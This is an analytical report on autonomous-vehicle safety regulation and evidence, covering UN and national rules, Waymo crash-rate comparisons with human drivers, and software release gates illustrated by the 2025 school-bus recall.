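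The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, quotes the main requirements from the draft of the global version. The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", its driving "shall not cause collisions", and it must comply with traffic rules. According to the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the draft also requires the car to respond to relevant road users, react properly to emergency and other priority vehicles, and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic.

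The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that, in critical situations, the car must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. After a collision, it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. These requirements are not defined numerically.

The Alliance objects that a ban on causing collisions is unachievable, because sensors can be obscured and cars need distance to stop. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, makes the absolute ban more workable by turning it into a duty to investigate and correct, which an authority can enforce. If the car is in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's own checks, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with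 the cause.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also summarises a British proposal under which the rule against unreasonable disruption still permits normal interaction, such as waiting at an unprotected turn, even if others have to adapt their speed. This would allow the car making the left turn to wait for a safe gap. But the summary does not say when waiting becomes unreasonable, so the developer would have to justify a limit like the one in the worked example.

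The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with periodic independent audits by people inside and outside the company. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. The Alliance complains that these rules extend to the qualifications of individual staff but set no benchmark for sufficient validation. Both complaints can be true, because detailed rules about the process don't specify how closely simulated drivers must match real ones.

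After release, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, report serious events within a short period and periodically describe wider trends. Cars must also store safety-related data. The draft's reporting thresholds include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad, but they are too narrow for social acceptability because neither covers a case where an oncoming driver brakes hard and avoids a crash.

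The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts don't address. The San Francisco power cut showed that this omission is serious. The group expects at least two rounds of amendments. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, likewise describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

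### When and where it applies

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had suggested a wait of about a month.

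Members that apply UN regulations under this agreement include the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country is not bound on that date if it objects or gives notice that it won't start applying the regulation then. The global version belongs to a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It binds a country only once that country writes it into its own rules.

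The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and the regulator can act afterwards if it finds a defect. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft and on its compatibility with American standards. Federal law requires those standards to be objective, and "competent and careful" is not an objective standard. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence. Rules for testing on public roads differ from state to state.

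The European Union has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and lists test scenarios, including one in which the car must respect the right of way when another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass marks. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN regulation into its approval system.

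China has chosen a binding national standard, GB 44721-2026. It covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operating domain. It excludes automated parking. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The industry ministry told Xinhua that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests (*China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

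IGARR's *China* (2026), from March, describes a version of China's national rule that combines an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. China's representative told the UN working party that the rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Under one of these, which concerns other road users, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

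### Who sets the pass mark

The main objection to safety cases is that the company that wants to release the car also decides what counts as safe enough. The UN's draft guidance leaves considerable room for this. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and would not presume that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer might use a reference driver who responds in 0.9 seconds, and another might use one who takes 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, the second driver travels 9 metres further before braking, so the second manufacturer's car faces an easier test.

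Companies may also look mainly for evidence that supports release. There is a precedent in military aviation, where a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Those preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. A developer whose cars have driven millions of miles could easily make the same mistake.

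Consumer Reports wants the American regulator to require independent assessment, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance replies that third-party review is also subjective, because it depends on the reviewer's judgement. That is a fair point, but it applies even more strongly to the manufacturer's own judgement. Both organisations object that the careful-driver standard lacks objective criteria.

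The best argument for safety cases is that fixed tests cannot cover open traffic. A left turn varies with the gap, the oncoming car's speed, the type of vehicle, the position of pedestrians, the light and the road surface. Ten values for each would produce a million combinations, while the Michigan test of left turns had 91 cases. If the test cases are public, a developer can also train the planner to pass them without improving its driving elsewhere.

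Existing track tests built around an emergency are also poorly suited to a car that slows down early enough to avoid one. *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving* describes testing Waymo's system with several of the most difficult procedures designed for driver-assistance systems. Most of the procedures could not properly assess collision avoidance, as they are meant to.

Fixed tests can also miss the behaviour that a rule demands. The European Transport Safety Council's *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* welcomed an earlier EU draft's requirement that cars anticipate hazards, but objected that the proposed tests didn't guarantee that anybody would check whether they did.

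These arguments show that fixed tests are insufficient, but they don't justify letting manufacturers choose every limit. The EU's parking rules suggest that regulators can set pass marks where speeds are low and situations are few. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) discuss concrete metrics and checklists as one way to make regulation specific, and stress that companies need legal certainty without overregulation. For open traffic, a regulator could set limits for a few common manoeuvres, such as how often a left turn may force someone to brake, and require a safety case for everything else.

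Authorities also need tests that the developer has not chosen. The UN regulation provides for confirmatory testing, and the draft guidance lets assessors use scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain, as well as scenarios drawn from the claims in the safety case. An assessor who suspected that the simulated drivers were too quick to brake could repeat the left turns with drivers who brake later, and so directly test the weakest part of the safety case, which a document review could not do.

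### Published cases and audits

Outsiders can see little of the safety cases behind current driverless services. Aurora's 2025 safety report and Motional's 2026 self-assessment explain how the companies organise their arguments, but they are summaries for the public. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) covers the approval decision in more detail, setting out criteria for judging the risk that remains in a new software release and discussing who should approve it. Readers can use it to examine Waymo's reasoning, but not to check whether a particular planner met a particular limit.

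Waymo also announced in late 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound process and follows it, which is useful evidence against the carelessness found in the Nimrod case. It is weaker evidence about any one claim, such as how the planner behaves at left turns, unless the auditors also examine the data and limits behind that claim. Companies could allow such checks without revealing their software by publishing the limit for each major sub-claim, the amount of driving that supports it and any unresolved doubts.

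## Comparing crash records with human drivers

A safety case includes predictions about how a car will behave on the road. Once a fleet is carrying passengers, analysts can test some of those predictions by comparing its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads. The result depends heavily on what they count as a crash and which human drivers they use for comparison.

### Making the two rates comparable

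In the United States, companies must report automated cars' crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. These reports include contacts that few human drivers would report to the police. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human crash data come mostly from police reports, so analysts need to compare an outcome that both sets of records capture reasonably well.

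| Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Any contact | No comparable record exists for human drivers |
| A crash that people would normally report to the police | Somebody has to judge which crashes qualify |
| Any reported injury | About a third of human injury crashes never reach the police |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | Fewer events, and nobody knows how many human cases go unreported |
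| Serious injury or death | Very few events |

The comparison depends on location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The injury crash rate of its San Francisco cars is 90% lower than that of local drivers, but only 66% lower than that of Phoenix drivers. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

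Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involve 3.3 vehicles. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 rather than 3.3 makes the fleet look less safe than it is.

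### A worked example

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes under manual control and incidents off public roads. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

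About 22% of the remaining 736 crashes qualified, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles. The ratio of the two rates is

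$$\frac{64/50}{4.06}=\frac{1.28}{4.06}\approx 0.315$$

or 68% fewer crashes. To allow for chance, an analyst can divide and multiply the ratio by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}}$, where $k$ is the number of crashes. For 64 crashes this factor is about 1.28 (by coincidence the same as the rate), which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, or 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places, so chance hardly affects their rate.

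The interval doesn't account for errors in judging which crashes people would report. If 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified, as in the whole sample, the 64 qualifying crashes came from a total of about 290. Counting all 290 would put Waymo's rate about 40% above the human one. That comparison would be unfair, but it shows how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

A more realistic error would have a much smaller effect. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard to the federal reports and accepted 26.8% of crashes, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. The same proportional increase would raise Waymo's count from 64 crashes to about 79 and leave a reduction of 61%.

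The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker San Francisco result.

### Waymo's newest figures

In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published rates and differences, and the intervals are calculated from those counts.

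| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

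Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of these crashes that drivers do not report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the correction explains little of the difference between the Waymo and human rates.

These are company figures, though other researchers can reproduce them from files Waymo publishes. The latest peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covers 56.7 million miles in four cities through January 2025. It found similar reductions in injury crashes: 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and 96% at intersections.

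Rear-end crashes are the weakest result in the table and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. However, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars, which is good evidence that abrupt braking by Waymo's cars is not causing rear-end crashes on a wide scale. The finding is weak evidence about milder braking that inconveniences the driver behind without causing a crash.

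Empty cars also lower injury counts because they have no occupants to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate even in empty cars. The airbag and injury results are nearly the same, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction in crash rates.

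Fatal crashes are still too rare for a firm estimate, so Waymo doesn't report them separately. At the American death rate given earlier, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, the 95% interval would run from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the human figure.

### What insurance claims add

Liability claims don't depend on police reports, and they come closer to measuring responsibility because the people who file them say the insured car harmed them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a comparison that the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

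| Compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Drivers of recent vehicles with modern driver assistance | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The second row matters because newer cars crash less often, and Waymo's fleet is new. The small difference between the rows suggests that vehicle age explains little of the reduction.

Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurance trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently. Sensors are expensive, so a fleet could have fewer claims but higher costs per repair.

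### Tesla and other operators

Companies must report crashes but not mileage. According to an IIHS study, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The study found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but Zoox's rate could be 10 crashes per million miles or 1, depending on whether its cars drove 1 million miles or 10 million.

Most federal reports about Tesla concern its driver-assistance system, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes their number more to the size of the fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Adjusting for mileage alone wouldn't make that record comparable with Waymo's, because an attentive driver can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists 47 contacts from Waymo's early testing over 6.1 million miles, nearly all with a trained operator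 at the wheel. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. Tesla's unsupervised cars avoid this problem, but a comparison still needs their mileage by city and a consistent definition of a crash.

The federal forms also complicate the comparison. Waymo records the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 gives 455 from Waymo and one from another company. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies tow cars that can't resume driving even when the damage is slight.

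Companies write the crash narratives too. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact show that the automated car struck the other vehicle, Jang's language model identified it from the narratives as the striking vehicle only 7 times. IIHS's human readers may have done better, but they relied on the same narratives. Jang therefore used the contact points to check which vehicle struck the other. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

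### Whether average drivers are the right comparison

Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low" because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover. The invented example used earlier for the British standard assumes that average drivers crash 40% more often than careful ones. On that assumption, IIHS's 68% reduction would become 56% against careful drivers. The criticism is fair, but the advantage would disappear only if average drivers crashed more than three times as often as careful ones.

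According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the results are also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it will report freeway results separately once it has enough freeway miles. Until then, the results are weak evidence about freeway merges.

### What the record shows about the planner

These comparisons measure a whole service, because sensors, the planner, the runtime checker, remote staff, maintenance and the choice of routes all contribute to a low crash rate. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance is part of the design and has helped the company expand safely. The effect of route choice is harder to separate, because the benchmark accounts for the area of the city but not for each turn. A fleet that went round the block to avoid difficult left turns would have fewer crashes with the same planner.

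The evidence on left turns is nonetheless encouraging. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' (0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on the definitions). But Jang couldn't measure how accurately the language model identified this type of crash, and the share includes crashes in which the other driver was turning. The share also doesn't measure how often these crashes happen, although Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections is also encouraging.

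The totals also combine many software versions. An earlier Waymo analysis counted 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the newest total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Better software may have contributed to this rough halving of the rate, but so could new cities and changes in method.

A new version starts without a crash record. By the 3/N rule, it would need about 2 million miles without an airbag crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and about 10 million to show the same against Waymo's own average. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a large fleet could collect that evidence within weeks, but only once the new version is on the road.

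### The child near a Santa Monica school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl during morning drop-off at a school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It was passing a queue of stopped cars at 17 mph when the girl got out of one of them and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

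In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a human driver. Such a model starts with the automated car's speed and behaviour from before the conflict, as Scanlon and colleagues explain for Waymo's reference driver. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the car braked well, but it can't show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed before the conflict.

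Simple physics shows why the approach speed matters. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to $v_1$, where

$$v_1^2=v_0^2-2bd$$

If the car braked at a constant rate $b$ over a distance $d$, slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives $2bd=17^2-6^2=253$. A car braking equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl if its speed had been below $\sqrt{253}$, or about 16 mph. This estimate is rough, because a slower car would have reached the spot later. Still, driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

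NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. The agency said it would examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it did after the impact. In Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before any child ran out.

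The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in time by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s². In its findings of 3 March, the NTSB neither reports a speeding violation nor determines a probable cause.

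A car can be within the speed limit and still be driving too fast for the people around it. If it hits a pedestrian outside a school at drop-off time, investigators could measure how fast careful drivers pass the school at that hour to help judge whether the car was going too fast. A crash table counts the collision as one pedestrian injury whether it was or not.

### What crash counts leave out

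Some crashes in the record have little to do with the planner. In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's method counts the worst injury in the whole sequence, so it would include the pedestrian's serious injury. With only three serious crashes in the record so far, one such case makes a noticeable difference.

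Many events that matter to other road users never enter the comparison.

| Event | Why the comparison misses it | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked streets | No contact | California's Public Utilities Commission, for long stoppages |
| Traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus | Usually no contact | Police, and NHTSA if it suspects a defect |
| Driving into a closed construction zone | Often no contact | NHTSA, through recalls |
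| Near misses and forced braking | No contact | Mainly the company, in its own logs |
| A crash between other vehicles | Waymo excludes crashes that didn't touch its car | Police, and NHTSA if someone alleges that the automated car contributed |
| Animals struck | No person need be hurt | No dedicated national record |
| Harmful behaviour after an impact | The crash still counts only once | NHTSA and NTSB investigators |

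Some of these events have had large consequences. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Collisions with animals led to protests in San Francisco, where a city supervisor called for residents to vote on whether driverless cars may operate (eWeek, *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*). A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet while pulling over after a collision. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) notes that a human driver would probably have stopped. An injury count would include that crash once, whether or not the car dragged the pedestrian.

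Incident databases cover some of the missing events, but their totals are hard to compare with human crash rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but warns that the incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and that the mileage is from California only, while the incidents are not limited to that state.

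In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, keep one up-to-date record per crash, stop companies from redacting whole narratives, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice. These changes would let outsiders compare companies and notice a worsening record sooner. Outsiders still couldn't measure consideration for other road users, because companies keep the logs that show who had to brake or wait. Regulators could require companies to report rates of forced braking and blocking time along with mileage, and could audit a sample of the underlying logs.

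## Controlling software updates and the school bus recall

A new software version has no crash record yet, so the decision to release it has to be based on other evidence. In autumn 2025, an update led some of Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses whose stop arms were still out.

### What retraining changes

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how far an update's effects can spread beyond its target. They treated one version each of two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as already in service. They then retrained both on seven groups of nuPlan scenarios, one group at a time, as a developer might when new driving logs arrive. To pass a test scenario, a planner had to drive for 20 seconds without an at-fault collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make reasonable progress.

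In the main experiment, each update to PlanTF changed the result in an average of 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it had just trained on. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would miss nearly all of them, including any that affected pedestrians. Some of the changes were noise, since two training runs with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

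The old version's safety case is therefore only a prediction about the new version. The developer can often reuse the argument but has to collect the evidence about behaviour again.

### A gate that approved worse planners

A release gate, the set of checks a new software version must pass, cannot be more reliable than the measure it uses. Li and colleagues retrained PlanTF 12 times, using four training methods and varying the random seed and the order of the scenario groups. All 12 final versions scored below the deployed version on every closed-loop measure.

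They then checked which versions would pass a gate based on open-loop error. One gate used the average distance from the human path on 5,120 stored samples, and another used the same kind of error over the first 8 seconds of the closed-loop scenarios. Each gate let through 6 of the 12 versions, and 7 versions passed at least one. All seven were worse than the deployed version in every closed-loop estimate, and the difference was statistically detectable for three.

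One of the approved versions had a path error 1.5 metres lower than before, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454. This is the weakness of open-loop scores described earlier, and here it would affect which planner is put on the road. Two versions with lower closed-loop estimates still passed a stricter gate that required a statistically clear improvement in the 8-second error.

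The researchers trained the deployed version of PlanTF themselves, and it was a fairly weak driver, so the result doesn't show how often a company's release gate would make this mistake. Open-loop error also helped detect a collapse in performance. When one version of Diffusion Planner fell from a closed-loop score of 0.823 to 0.318, its path error nearly quadrupled. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to detect collapses and closed-loop tests to decide on release.

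### Building the gate

The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Check | What the developer compares | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression scenarios | The new version with a list of cases it must pass | Any failure involving a legal duty or a person on foot |
| Closed-loop comparison | Both versions in the same scenarios, with reactive agents | Detectably more failures, forced braking or blocking time |
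| Staged rollout | Updated cars with the rest of the fleet, on the same streets | A higher rate of serious events per encounter |
| Withdrawal triggers | Events on the road with limits set before release | Two confirmed passes of a stopped school bus in 30 days |

Regression scenarios come from past failures, recalls and traffic law. Developers should keep them fixed so that results from different versions are comparable, and withhold some from the people who train the planner.

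In the closed-loop comparison, both versions drive the same scenarios, so only those with a changed result help to tell them apart. If neither version is better, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of at least $b$ losses among $n$ changes is then

$$P=\sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-n}$$

The approved PlanTF version that scored 0.454 failed 9 scenarios that the deployed version had passed, and passed 5 that the deployed version had failed. Chance alone would produce at least 9 losses among 14 changes 21% of the time. Another version lost 19 scenarios and gained 4. Chance alone would produce at least that many losses among 23 changes about once in 770 comparisons.

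An inconclusive test doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. With 56 scenarios, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 0.17 or more in PlanTF's score. They estimate that detecting a change of 0.05 would take about 90 scenarios in each of the seven groups. When they tested eight of the retrained planners on a set of that size, all eight scored below the deployed versions, including two that had looked about equal on the smaller set.

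During a staged rollout, the developer should count relevant encounters as well as miles. Suppose an update causes cars to illegally pass 1 in 500 stopped school buses, and 150 cars receive it first. If each car meets two stopped buses a week, the group has 300 encounters in the first week and a 55% chance of no violations. The group needs about 1,500 encounters, which take five weeks, for a 95% chance of at least one violation. During school holidays, the cars might drive for a month without meeting a stopped bus.

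Withdrawing an update can mean returning to the previous version, which the developer must keep ready, or restricting where and when the cars drive. Returning to the previous version brings back any faults the update fixed. It makes sense to choose the triggers for withdrawal before release, because afterwards the people deciding also have to keep the service running.

### How courtesy led cars past school buses

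American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off. Under Texas law, drivers who meet a bus showing these signals must stop and remain stopped.

Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive past the school bus's flashing lights or stop arm to clear the way.

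| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | The software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company links to this fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
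| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The fault caused no collisions. Every affected car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall, so the filing made the fault public without changing the cars.

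NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation on 17 October, describes a better-known event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A car approached a bus from a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

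### The engineering lessons

The cars were making way for the bus, which is a courtesy in most traffic, but when the stop arm is out, the legal duty to stay stopped overrides it. After Waymo's fix, the system no longer puts keeping out of the way above remaining stopped for the bus. In the terms of the rulebooks described earlier, the duty to stop should have ranked higher from the start. A runtime checker that treated an extended stop arm as a closed gate would also have rejected the path, regardless of how the planner arrived at it.

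Testing each part separately could easily have missed the fault. The feature for making way had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average than the old one. A prediction that the bus driver wants to leave may even be correct, because the driver does want to leave once the children are safe. The violation appeared only when the new predictions activated the old feature beside a stopped school bus, so a test had to combine all three to find it.

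The delay in withdrawing the software also mattered. Waymo decided on a fix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 18 days later. Under the release gate's illustrative trigger, a second confirmed violation in late September would have returned the fleet to the previous release. That would have prevented most of the 12 citations, if the older software was still fit to use.

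Waymo had the information to apply such a trigger. Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had paid each ticket on time. Pickford also complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. Comparing a whole fleet with individual drivers is somewhat unfair, but the same planner drives every car in the fleet, so a ticket for one car is a warning about all of them.

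### A regression test for the first fault

The test places the car near a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Each run begins with enough distance for the car to stop comfortably. The central requirement, using the notation introduced for traffic rules, is

$$G\big(\text{active}_b\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{pass}_{e,b}\big)$$

Whenever the signals of bus $b$ are active, the automated car $e$ must not pass the point where the law requires it to wait. This rule also prohibits the car from slowing to 5 mph and passing that point without stopping.

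The developer varies three things:

- The car approaches from behind the bus, from the opposite direction, from a side street or in the next lane.
- The signals stay on for 10, 30, 60 or 90 seconds, in case the planner loses patience.
- The car is in the way of the school bus alone, of a public bus waiting behind it, or of a second school bus waiting behind it.

These choices give 48 cases, and the developer runs each one twice, for a total of 96 runs per software version. In one run, the car uses its own predictions. In the other, the tester replaces them with a confident prediction that the school bus or the vehicle behind is about to move.

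The runs with the car's own predictions should have shown a difference between the August release and the previous one, because Waymo saw the behaviour only after the prediction method changed. The runs with replaced predictions might have exposed the problem even earlier. If the previous release also prioritised making way over staying stopped, a strong enough prediction would have made the car move.

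The test also needs two controls, so that a planner can't pass by staying stopped. The car must start moving within 3 seconds once the signals are off and the road is clear. It must also make way when a public bus with no stop arm needs room to pull out.

### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a 20 November letter from the city's school district to Waymo, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a more thorough fix.

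Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed. The last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the fix didn't reach every car until three days later. Waymo told the district too early that the updates were in place.

The later violations are harder to explain. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* quotes a complaint that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. That week, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo still considered its fix sufficient and had declined to suspend service around schools.

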